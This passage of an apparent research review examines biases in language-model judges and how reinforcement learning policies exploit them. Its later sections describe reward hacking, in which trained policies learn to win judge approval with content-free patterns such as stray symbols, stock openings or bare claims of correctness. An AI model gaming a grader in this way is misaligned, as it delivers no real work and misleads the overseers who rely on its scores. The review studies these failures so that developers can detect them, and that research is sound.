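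A judge's bias can keep its sign across tasks but change in size, or keep its size but change in rank among judges. Suppose judge A's length bias is +0.20 on both mathematics and coding questions, while judge B's is +0.10 on mathematics and +0.30 on coding. B's bias stays positive but grows, which moves A from first place to second even though A's bias is the same on both tasks. A judge can also keep its rank when the size of its bias changes. Among six of the judges that Pombal and colleagues tested, GPT-5 had the highest self-preference ratio on instruction following, code and medicine, although the ratio was about 1.5 on two of these and 20 on the third.

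The sign of a judge's bias matters most for a policy in training. A policy that always adds headings gains on every question if the judge always rewards them, though more on some questions than on others. It gains little overall if the judge rewards headings on some questions and penalises them on others.

### Rewording the prompt

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) present a rebuilt benchmark with 880 items and 25 judges, which shows every pair in both orders. The median judge chooses the first answer 51.8% of the time on one pairwise task and 50.4% on the other, and no judge exceeds 60%. Soumik cites an early version of the benchmark for the finding that eight of nine judges always chose the first answer on pairwise tasks. That finding no longer stands because, as *JudgeSense* explains, the early version put the correct answer first in every pair, so a judge that always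 chose the first answer looked the same as one that was always right.

The rebuilt benchmark has four tasks. Judges decide whether a statement is true, rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, choose the more relevant of two passages, and choose the answer that people preferred. For each item, the judge receives the same request in two wordings, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also sees each wording twice, which shows how often its verdict changes when nothing else does:

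cost of rewording = agreement between repeats of one wording − agreement between the two wordings

Rewording changed an extra 18.1 verdicts in 100 on coherence, 5.7 on factual statements, 4.5 on preferred answers and 3.4 on relevance. After allowing for the similarity of models from the same developer, only the results for coherence and factual statements clearly exceeded 2 in 100, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider meaningful. Much of the effect on coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ratings to switch between. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the effect fell to 7.4 in 100.

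Which judge is more sensitive to rewording depends on the task. On factual statements, rewording lowered Llama 3.3-70B's score by 4.8 points and Mistral Medium's by 9.2, but on coherence it lowered Llama's by 22.0 and Mistral's by 8.6.

These figures measure how often verdicts change, not whether the bias changes. A judge could reverse five verdicts in 100 at random and still prefer longer answers as much as before. To test whether a length bias persists when the prompt is reworded, researchers would need to compare how often the longer answer wins under each wording.

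### Changing the rating scale

The numbers on a rating scale are only labels, so a judge should reach the same assessment whether "excellent" is 5 or 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five benchmarks. Each judge scored the answers twice on the normal scale and once on a reversed one. The researchers converted the reversed scores back and calculated how much less they agreed with the normal scores than the two normal runs agreed with each other. These are the differences for four judges, in percentage points:

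| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

(MT-Bench used a ten-point scale, which leaves more room for disagreement, so its figures are not comparable with the others.)

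The effect of reversing the scale was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, but its size and the ranking of judges varied. GPT-4o-mini had the largest effect of the seven judges on three benchmarks, but on RewardBench Gemma's effect was more than three times GPT-4o-mini's. Some of these estimates are rough. For example, the confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's estimate of 24.2 extends to 35.0. The measure counts any disagreement, so it can't show whether reversing the scale makes a judge harsher or more generous.

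Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, measured the direction of bias in ten judges, which rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences using three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. They calculated bias as the judge's average rating minus the average human rating, after converting ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the rating scale reversed the sign of the bias in 40% of cases for sentiment and 53% for toxicity. The paper describes these figures as shares of pairs of settings, but they are more likely to be the share of cases in which at least one setting reversed the sign. The paper's figure for changing the model is 83%, and ten models can have opposite signs in at most 56% of pairs.

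Many of the reversals were trivial. The average bias was only 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, so a slight change could reverse its sign. The largest shift from changing the scale was 0.93 points, and most of the effect on toxicity came from the −3 to 3 scale. Judges overrated toxicity on that scale, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than the midpoint.

In another test, the same judges received the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and marked a model's answers right or wrong. With a short prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers marked right. With a long prompt that included detailed instructions and examples, this share fell to 52.4%. Nine of the ten judges became stricter, but their accuracy hardly changed.

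Gemini 3.7 Flash was the clearest example of a judge whose bias kept the same direction across prompts. At least 96.6% of its errors favoured the answer under every prompt. This may partly reflect a preference for its own model family, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, or about 21 errors each, so the figures for any one judge are imprecise.

A rubric's content also affects the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which shares its main title with the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, reports that a probe could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This is not necessarily a bias, because some criteria are harder to meet than others.

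### From one task to another

The most striking evidence that judges change between tasks is about their accuracy rather than their biases. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3-70B ranked 5th of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and 11 judges moved at least four places between benchmarks. This is partly because the judges' scores are very close together on MT-Bench, where Llama's kappa was 0.465 and the best judge's was 0.511. On JudgeBench, Llama's kappa was 0.283 and the best judge's was 0.875.

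Yang and colleagues similarly found that results depended on the test. The largest Qwen3 model was more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (68% versus 46%), but both scored about 78% on PandaLM, another set of pairwise comparisons. Neither result shows that a bias changed, because a judge's accuracy also depends on how many random errors it makes.

Few studies have measured one bias in the same judge across several subjects. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* does so within medicine. The average self-preference was positive in every specialty, from 0.91 places in the ranking for radiology to 1.54 for family medicine. The judges differed much more from one another, with averages from 0.32 to 2.94 places. When the researchers shuffled the specialty labels at random, differences between specialties as large as the real ones were not unusual. Within medicine, self-preference therefore seems stable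 in direction and fairly stable in size, but this may not hold across subjects that are less alike, such as medicine and programming.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) tests a single small judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on a wider range of subjects. The researchers added misleading cues to material from nine benchmarks and recorded how the judge's scores changed. Negative cues about the source's prestige and about consensus both consistently lowered scores, but only the prestige cue had a similar-sized effect across benchmarks. It lowered scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points on all nine. The consensus cue lowered them by about 1.2 points on benchmarks that mainly test knowledge, including one on medical research, and by about 2 points on two others, including one on common sense.

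There is less evidence for particular professions. In software engineering, *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites work in which redundant code swayed judges even though it didn't change what the program did. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 8 of 49 studies had tested for a specific judge bias. There seem to be no comparable measurements for law.

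### From one language to another

Averaged over its judges, *PRIMEAPE* found a preference for the first answer in every language and on every criterion. The preference was more than three times as strong when judges compared relevance (+0.20) as when they compared naturalness (+0.06). The preference for longer answers also varied in strength. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge chose the longer answer 79% of the time in Spanish and 54% in Yoruba, where the effect was close to zero. Individual judges can still lean the other way, since these figures are averages.

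*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, in four languages. KC took ten good answers in each language and damaged copies of them, for example by shuffling sentences, changing numbers or adding repetition. The judge compared each damaged copy with the original in both orders, making 200 judgments per language.

| Language | Chose the original | Position bias (+ = first answer) | Chose the padded copy | Same verdict in both orders |
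|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | +0.07 | 7.5% | 63% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | +0.09 | 25.0% | 67% |
| Arabic | 77.0% | −0.04 | 17.5% | 64% |
| Swahili | 66.0% | −0.08 | 17.5% | 48% |

The position bias changes sign, but the differences are too small to mean much. The margin of error on each figure would be more than 0.1 even if all 200 judgments were independent, and they aren't, because they come from only ten answers. The padding results come from only 40 judgments per language, in which the judge chose the padded answer 3 times in English and 10 times in Hindi. It usually rejected the padding in every language.

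KC also combines accuracy, consistency and bias into one reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. KC calls this a 23-point gap, but it is 16 points, or 23% of the Hindi score. The judge scored lower in Swahili because it was less accurate and less consistent. Bias doesn't explain any of the gap, since the penalty for position bias was slightly larger in Hindi.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) paired answers in different languages and found that most judges preferred the English one whether or not it was correct. The language of the answer mattered more than the language of the question. A policy that can choose its language could therefore gain by switching to English.

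Tests in English are weak evidence that a judge can be trusted in other languages, but developers sometimes have no other tests. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an Arabic evaluation that relied on a judging method validated only in English.

### Agents, images and speech

Judges also grade agent trajectories, which are records of the steps and tool calls an AI agent made while carrying out a task. *BabelJudge* describes nine ways to damage a trajectory, including padding it with repeated steps to test for length bias, but gives no results for these tests.

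*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) studied 26 judges that accept images, mainly testing whether they use all of their input. One test replaced the image with a black one and measured how far the score fell, as a share of the largest possible fall. The average was 29%, with 91% for Gemini 3 Pro and 19% for GPT-5.1. Many judges therefore gave high scores to answers about a picture they had not been shown.

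In a smaller test on five judges, Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two answers and, separately, offered a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning. Some judges were much more sensitive to order than others. Wordiness affected the judges more than order did, and some strongly preferred the longer version. The test compared the two biases on image tasks, so it doesn't show whether adding an image strengthens either.

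For speech, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) found that all its model judges favoured longer responses, by 17.3% compared with 12.9% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the first response by 4.7%, although it had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench. It favoured longer responses, as it did with Soumik's padded text, but the spoken responses were not matched for content, and people also preferred the longer ones.

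### Which biases keep their sign

Position bias has the least stable direction. Moving the article from the start of the prompt to the end reversed DeepSeek-V3.1's preference. Flip rates, the JudgeSense results and the tests with reversed scales show the size of an effect but not its direction.

The direction of a length bias can depend on what makes a response longer. Skywork's reward model penalised padding but favoured length elsewhere. The prompt may matter too, since asking GPT-4o for step-by-step reasoning moved it from near neutrality to a preference for padding.

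The preference for markdown is steadier. Of the five judges Soumik tested, only GPT-4o favoured prose on any topic, and its overall preference was weak. But the test was small and entirely in English.

Self-preference follows a similar pattern. GPT-5's self-preference ratio was above 1 on all three of Pombal and colleagues' benchmarks, while several judges with weaker preferences had ratios above 1 on some and below 1 on others.

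Strong biases are more likely to keep their sign, partly because reversing them takes a larger change. If a policy is trained against a judge that strongly prefers markdown, adding headings would therefore probably raise its scores on most questions, but not necessarily if the judge's preference is weak.

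## What judges from different families share

A policy that learns to score well with one judge will also score better with another only if the second judge rewards what the policy learned. The claim that language-model judges share biases can mean three things.

Judges have a *shared preference* when the same feature shifts all their verdicts in the same direction. For example, a bold heading might raise the score every judge gives the correct Everest answer. Judges have *parallel preferences* when they follow the same rule but it leads them to favour different answers. If a Claude judge favours Claude's answers and a Gemini judge favours Gemini's, the bias pushes them towards opposite verdicts when they compare one answer from each model. Judges have a *shared susceptibility*, the weakest of the three similarities, when irrelevant features sway them all, but the features differ or the same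 feature helps with one judge and hurts with another.

The size of a bias can show only that judges are susceptible to it, not that they share a direction. Norman and colleagues measured slot preferences from 0.002 to 0.192, but these values would be the same if half the judges favoured the first answer and half the second.

### Four biases by developer

The table gives the direction of each bias for judges from four developers. Padding and markdown scores run from −1 to +1, and a positive score means the judge favours the feature. For a judge's own answers, a ratio above 1 means the judge wrongly passes its own failures more often than other models'.

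| Developer | Position | Padding | Markdown | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Second (Haiku 4.5) | −0.12 (Sonnet 4); penalty (Sonnet 5.5) | +0.68 (Sonnet 4) | 0.9 to 1.8 (Sonnet 4.5) |
| Google | Neither (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | +0.40 (2.5 Pro); +0.24 (2.5 Flash); penalty (3.8 Flash) | +0.76 (2.5 Pro); +0.72 (2.5 Flash) | 1.0 to 1.1 (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Meta | First (Llama 4 Maverick) | +0.44 (Llama 3.3-70B) | +0.40 (Llama 3.3-70B) | 0.7 to 1.3 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
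| OpenAI | First or second, depending on the study (GPT-4o-mini) | −0.04 (GPT-4o); penalty (GPT-6.1 Sol) | +0.10 (GPT-4o) | 1.5 to 20 (GPT-5) |

A preference for Markdown comes closest to being shared. Four of the five judges clearly favour it, and those four come from three developers. But all five scores come from Soumik's 2025 tests, and newer judges may differ, as they do on length.

A judge's age seems to matter more than its developer in how it scores padding. The 2026 judges in the table all penalise padding, including Google's, whose older models rewarded it. Judges can share one preference and differ on many others. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) found that answers restyled to suit one judge often failed to sway others, although all five judges rewarded length.

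Judges from different families are all affected by the order of the answers, but a single test can make them seem to favor the same position. In Couch (2025), *Exploring Biases in GPT-4o, Claude, and Qwen2.5 Judgements*, all three judges chose the first answer about 75% of the time. Couch notes that showing each pair in both orders would be a more rigorous test. The layout of a prompt can reverse which position a judge favors, so three judges may agree only because they received the same layout.

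Judges with a self-preference bias each favour their own outputs, but some judges lack this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models and found that judges may favour or disfavour their own outputs.

### What judges notice and what they reward

The table covers only features that researchers already suspected. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a broader set of 87 attributes, including clarity, factual accuracy, verbosity, assertiveness and depth. Their 21 judges came from seven model families, none of them Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and compared 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked the better response and, in separate prompts, the response that had more of each attribute. The researchers asked each attribute question with the responses in both orders, and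 kept an answer only if the judge picked the same response both times.

Judges often agreed about the attributes even when they disagreed about the winner. Two judges gave matching attribute answers 91.9% of the time when they chose the same winner and 85.9% of the time when they chose different winners. These figures exclude two small Qwen models that chose the second response about 80% of the time. For one pair of home workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 the second, but all 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

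Cao and colleagues call this pattern "hidden consensus", but the pattern depends on which comparisons are counted. When two judges chose different winners, both gave a usable answer to only 22% of the attribute questions, presumably those where the difference was clearest. When the responses were shown in only one order and no filter was applied, the judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time, no more often than they agreed on winners (76.7%).

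The judges also agreed more on some qualities than on others. Across all 21 judges, those that chose different winners still agreed 92.5% of the time on which response was more verbose, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. So when judges reach opposite verdicts on a long answer, it is seldom because they disagree about which answer is longer.

To estimate how much each attribute counts, the researchers fitted a regression to each judge's choices:

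P(judge prefers A) = logistic(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d is +1 if the judge finds more of that attribute in response A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. Each w is the weight of that attribute, and b is a constant.

The weights of two different judges had an average correlation of 0.609. If all the judges had identical priorities, errors in the estimates would have lowered the correlation only to about 0.94, so the judges' priorities do differ. But when every judge was fitted to the same set of attribute judgments, all 19 gave positive weight to a correct final answer and to the quality of the strategy.

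Outside that core, a judge's family predicts its priorities better for some families than for others. Five of the six Qwen models in this analysis gave their largest positive weight to calibration, which is roughly how well an answer's confidence matches its reliability. The Gemma models were less alike. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. Mistral Small was the only judge with formatting among its three largest positive weights, but it ran with an extra system prompt that may have affected its choices.

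Judges gave little weight to assertiveness, formatting or depth. On a scale where 1 is the average size of an attribute's weight, assertiveness scored 0.64, formatting 0.41 and depth 0.27, the lowest of the 87 attributes.

This doesn't contradict the markdown results, because the regression divides credit among attributes that tend to occur together, such as depth, detail, informativeness and explanatory depth. If bullet points make a judge rate an answer as clearer, the regression may attribute their effect to clarity instead of formatting.

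The large weight on correctness is ambiguous too. Judges agreed on which final answer was more correct 91.9% of the time when they chose the same winner, and 66.0% of the time when they chose different winners. They may have chosen the answer they thought correct, or they may have called an answer correct because they already preferred it.

### Replacing the judge

Differences in judges' priorities can change which models rank highest. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and had five judges compare answers from nine models released in 2025. They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a vote from the user who had made the request. Every judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, the comparison counted as a tie.

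Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of the nine models with the voters' ranking, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine models make 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.667 means the judge reversed six of them. The last three columns show how many more points out of 100 the judge gave each developer's models than the voters did.

| Judge | τ | Pairs reversed | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
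|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.667 | 6 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.889 | 2 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.167 | 15 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.889 | 2 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Han and Kim predicted a median τ above 0.8, but it was 0.667. The voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth.

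The rankings alone don't prove that the judges were biased. With only nine models, random errors at each judge's actual error rate could have produced a τ as low as the one observed. GPT-6 Luna, the outlier, also ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its result. The preferences by developer are better evidence of a systematic difference.

The evidence for family preference is mixed. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's models more than the voters did, but Haiku disfavoured Anthropic's models, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's over OpenAI's. Haiku and Flash-Lite have almost the same profile despite coming from rival developers.

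Comparing judges with voters also mixes family preference with anything that judges in general value more than voters do. Awuni and colleagues avoided this by comparing different judges on the same family's answers. With these figures, the result of that comparison depends heavily on whether GPT-6 Luna is included. The three Anthropic judges gave Anthropic's models about 4 points less, on average, than GPT-6 Luna and Flash-Lite did, but about 13 points more than Flash-Lite alone did.

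All five judges scored models from Mistral and Alibaba 3 to 19 points lower than the voters did. The votes record what users liked, so the gap could reflect a shared bias, or the judges could have noticed faults that the voters missed.

A developer without human votes might check one judge's conclusions against another's. This helped with GPT-6 Luna, because a second judge contradicted most of its wrong conclusions. It didn't help with Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two judges closest to the voters. Each matched the voters on 22 of the 23 pairs of models where the voters had a clear preference, and both got the same pair wrong.

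### When twelve judges agree

In a larger study, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026, Arena had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from that year. According to Han and Kim's summary, most of the judges favoured their own and related models' responses, but the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

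The twelve judges may agree because they share a preference that people don't have. Ding (2026) argues in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that models can agree because of a shared bias, a memorised rule of thumb or a preference for an option's position, as well as because they are right. Twelve identical verdicts would almost never be wrong if the judges were usually right and made their errors independently.

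Each comparison had only one vote, which may also be the problem. A user who had unusual taste or skimmed both answers would appear to contradict all twelve judges. Human experts agreed with each other more often than that on MT-Bench (81%), but some of the models compared there differed greatly in quality, which makes agreement easier.

Han and Kim's data suggest that noisy votes explain a good part of the gap. Haiku and Flash-Lite often disagreed with individual voters but nearly reproduced the ranking from thousands of votes. Collecting several more votes on each of the unanimous comparisons would help settle this. If most people sided with the judges, the original votes were mainly noise. If people remained split or preferred the other response, the judges probably share a preference, or a standard of accuracy, that most users do not.

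### Why preferences might converge or diverge

Nobody has yet established why judges share some preferences and not others, but there are several plausible causes.

One possible source of shared biases is similar human ratings. Developers train models on people's choices between answers, so if raters at different companies like the same things, the resulting judges will too. This would explain a shared preference that people also have, such as the old preference for longer answers. It explains the markdown results less well, because most of the judges favoured markdown much more than Soumik's human readers did, so training would have had to amplify the raters' preference.

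Ratings can also give judges different biases, because datasets differ in which responses they label as better. In Cao and colleagues' collection, the more verbose response was labeled as preferred 79% of the time in Nectar, whose labels come from an AI model, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. Two judges trained on these datasets could easily learn opposite preferences about length.

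Judges may also converge because developers train models on each other's outputs, which can make one model's style familiar to another. In that case, judges with similar training data should have similar preferences, whichever company made them. The experiment that trained Llama and Qwen models on the same conversations offers only limited support, because it did not test whether the two came to share preferences for length or formatting.

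Judges can diverge when developers correct known biases at different times and with different success. The split over padding between the older and newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested may be an example. But if every developer trains against the same well-known bias and slightly overcorrects, the judges end up sharing the opposite preference. That may be why the 2026 judges in the table all penalise padding.

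Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the errors of frontier judges from different providers were about as correlated (0.42) as those of different Gemini models (0.40). Training three small models with GRPO slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is evidence that preference training alone does not cause the shared errors.

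Researchers could separate the causes by giving one model the same controlled pairs after each stage of its training. If a preference for markdown appeared before the model learned from any ratings, those ratings could not have caused it. If it appeared only after the model trained on another model's answers, those answers would be the likely source. To measure the effect of correction, researchers would need to compare two copies of a model that differ only in whether the developer curated the preference data.

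## Which judge biases reinforcement learning finds

A judge's bias, even a strong one, can shape the policy it trains only under four conditions. The policy must control the feature that the judge favours. It must already produce the feature sometimes, because training cannot reinforce an answer that never occurs. The judge must raise the score for the feature by more than it lowers the score for any resulting loss of quality. And the policy's answers to the same prompt must differ in the feature, because GRPO compares those answers only with each other.

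Suppose a judge adds a point for a bold heading, and the policy writes eight answers to the question about boiling water on Everest. If three of them have headings, those three score above the group's average, and training makes headings more common. If all eight have headings, or none do, the judge's bias doesn't change how the answers score relative to each other, so it has no effect on training.

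### Position and self-preference

The policy can't exploit position bias, because it doesn't control where its answer appears. If the order is random, the bias only adds noise to the reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order of answers when it collects rewards. The noise can be large. One reward model in that study scored 75.8 on a benchmark with the answers in one order and 29.6 in the other.

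In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how this noise affects training. They used GRPO to train an image generator, with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B comparing the eight images for each prompt in pairs. When the judge saw each pair once, the image shown first won 62.5% of the time. The software always put the earlier sample first, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last. A generator cannot exploit this bias, because an image's place in the sampling order is unrelated to its content, but the bias made part of every reward depend on chance.

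A separate scoring model preferred the trained generator's images to the untrained one's on 62.6% of prompts. When the judge saw each pair in both orders and the software added up the strength of its two preferences, the figure rose to 66.4%. Most of that gain may come from using preference strength, since judging both orders and counting only the verdicts gave 63.2%. Counting only the verdicts also turned every pair on which the two orders disagreed into a tie, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how much position bias lowers the figure.

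Self-preference, in its simplest form, fails the condition that answers must differ, because GRPO subtracts out any bonus that every answer in the group receives. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a more general version of this. Many training methods maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best policy under that objective is:

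new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies every term by exp(c/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. In practice the bonus may not be constant. A judge whose scale stops at 10 cannot add two points to a 9, so a generous judge may reduce the score differences between good answers.

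The policy's eight answers may still differ in familiarity, with some reading more like the judge's own writing than others. Chen and colleagues found in *Beyond the Surface* that a text's style affects how strongly a judge prefers its own writing. If the judge scores the more familiar answers higher, training will push the policy towards the judge's style. This would happen with a policy from any model family, although one from the judge's own family might start closer to that style. No published training run seems to have isolated the effect.

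### Length and style

Length and style can meet all four conditions. A policy controls the length and formatting of its answers, and its answers to one prompt usually vary in both. It is uncertain whether a judge will reward these features. Some of the judges that Soumik tested favoured padding, and others did not.

Answers often grow longer during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average response went from 2,086 characters to 5,778 in one experiment, and from 2,067 to 3,444 in another on medical questions. In the first experiment, longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that required something to be absent. A judge that applied the rubric perfectly would also reward longer answers, because they have more room to include what the rubric requires,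 so this pattern need not be a length bias.

The training algorithm may also contribute. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on model-written code, cites a finding that GRPO artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. *Cliff* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. It measures the pressure on length by multiplying each answer's advantage by its length and summing the products. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so with right-or-wrong rewards the total is positive only if correct answers are longer on average than incorrect ones. The two accounts probably differ in how they weight tokens. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty, while the analysis in *Cliff* gives every token the same weight.

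*Cliff* concludes that a policy cannot gain from length alone unless longer answers are more often correct. This holds when an answer key supplies the reward. When a judge supplies it, the reward depends on whether the judge accepts the answer, and the same calculation shows that GRPO amplifies any relationship between length and the judge's approval.

Penalising length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against a reward model and subtracted points in proportion to each answer's length. The answers became shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty shifted the pressure from one feature to another. But shorter answers have less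 room for qualifications, so brevity itself may explain some of the added confidence.

### What an accepted answer is worth

How strongly GRPO reinforces a feature depends on how the other answers in the group scored. The calculation is simplest when the judge only accepts an answer (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses groups of eight and computes each answer's advantage in the usual GRPO way, subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

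Let q be the share of the eight answers that the judge accepts. The group mean is then q, and an accepted answer lies 1 − q above it. The 8q accepted answers each have a squared deviation of (1 − q)², and the 8(1 − q) rejected ones each have q². These add up to 8q(1 − q). Dividing by 7, as is usual for a sample of eight, and taking the square root gives the standard deviation. Therefore:

advantage of an accepted answer = (1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

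(Dividing by 8 instead, as in the four-answer example near the start, makes every advantage about 7% larger.)

| Answers accepted out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.54 | −1.62 |

If the judge accepts only one of the eight answers in a group, that answer gets an advantage more than four times as large as it would if the judge accepted six. If the judge accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero. A judge's mistake therefore matters most on questions that the policy rarely answers correctly, where the answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward.

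### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether one can tell before training which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit. Their judges compared the policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. The weaknesses were crude. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics at all, such as stray symbols, stock opening phrases or bare claims to be correct. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns and calculated the exposure of each:

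exposure = how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

Multiplying by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern in each step. In one run the policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote 256 answers per step. Before training, 2.13% of its answers followed pattern A and 0.59% followed pattern B. The judge accepted A on 61% of problems and B on 90%.

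A: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded answers per step

B: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewarded answers per step

The policy exploited A first, at step 60, although B's higher false-positive rate made it look more dangerous. A had more than twice as much exposure as B. Before the run, Lyu and colleagues had recorded a predicted range of step 44 to step 153.

Lyu and colleagues had to plant these patterns because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 answers followed any of the 14. Even a judge that accepted every such answer would have given almost no rewards for them. The researchers first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, with about a quarter of them replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how well it fooled the judge.

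The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is frequency multiplied by false-positive rate. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest frequency in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest frequency nor the highest false-positive rate. In the three runs without planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing.

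Those 12 runs are less independent than they look, because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. Six further runs give stronger evidence. Each had its own fine-tuned policy and only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern would win, and either frequency or the false-positive rate predicted the other. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs. In another four runs, a rule blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted which of the others would win in three of the four.

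The false-positive rate still separated the patterns that a policy exploited from those it did not, scoring 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exposure scored 0.974. A developer who tests only the judge will therefore find most of the dangerous patterns, but will not learn which of them a policy will exploit first.

Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern appeared later and had replaced the first by step 300. Once most answers in a group follow one pattern, the group's average score is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often can score above it.

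### Why hard questions matter

Lyu and colleagues trained 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. Before training, the policy had solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. In seven of the pairs, the policy trained on hard problems exploited the judge. None of the policies trained on easy problems did.

The size of the advantage explains part of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. By the formula above, an accepted exploit therefore received an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

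But a pattern must also beat the policy's ordinary answers. Lyu and colleagues give a measure of how it does on average, with q again as the share of answers that the judge accepts:

average advantage of a pattern ≈ (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

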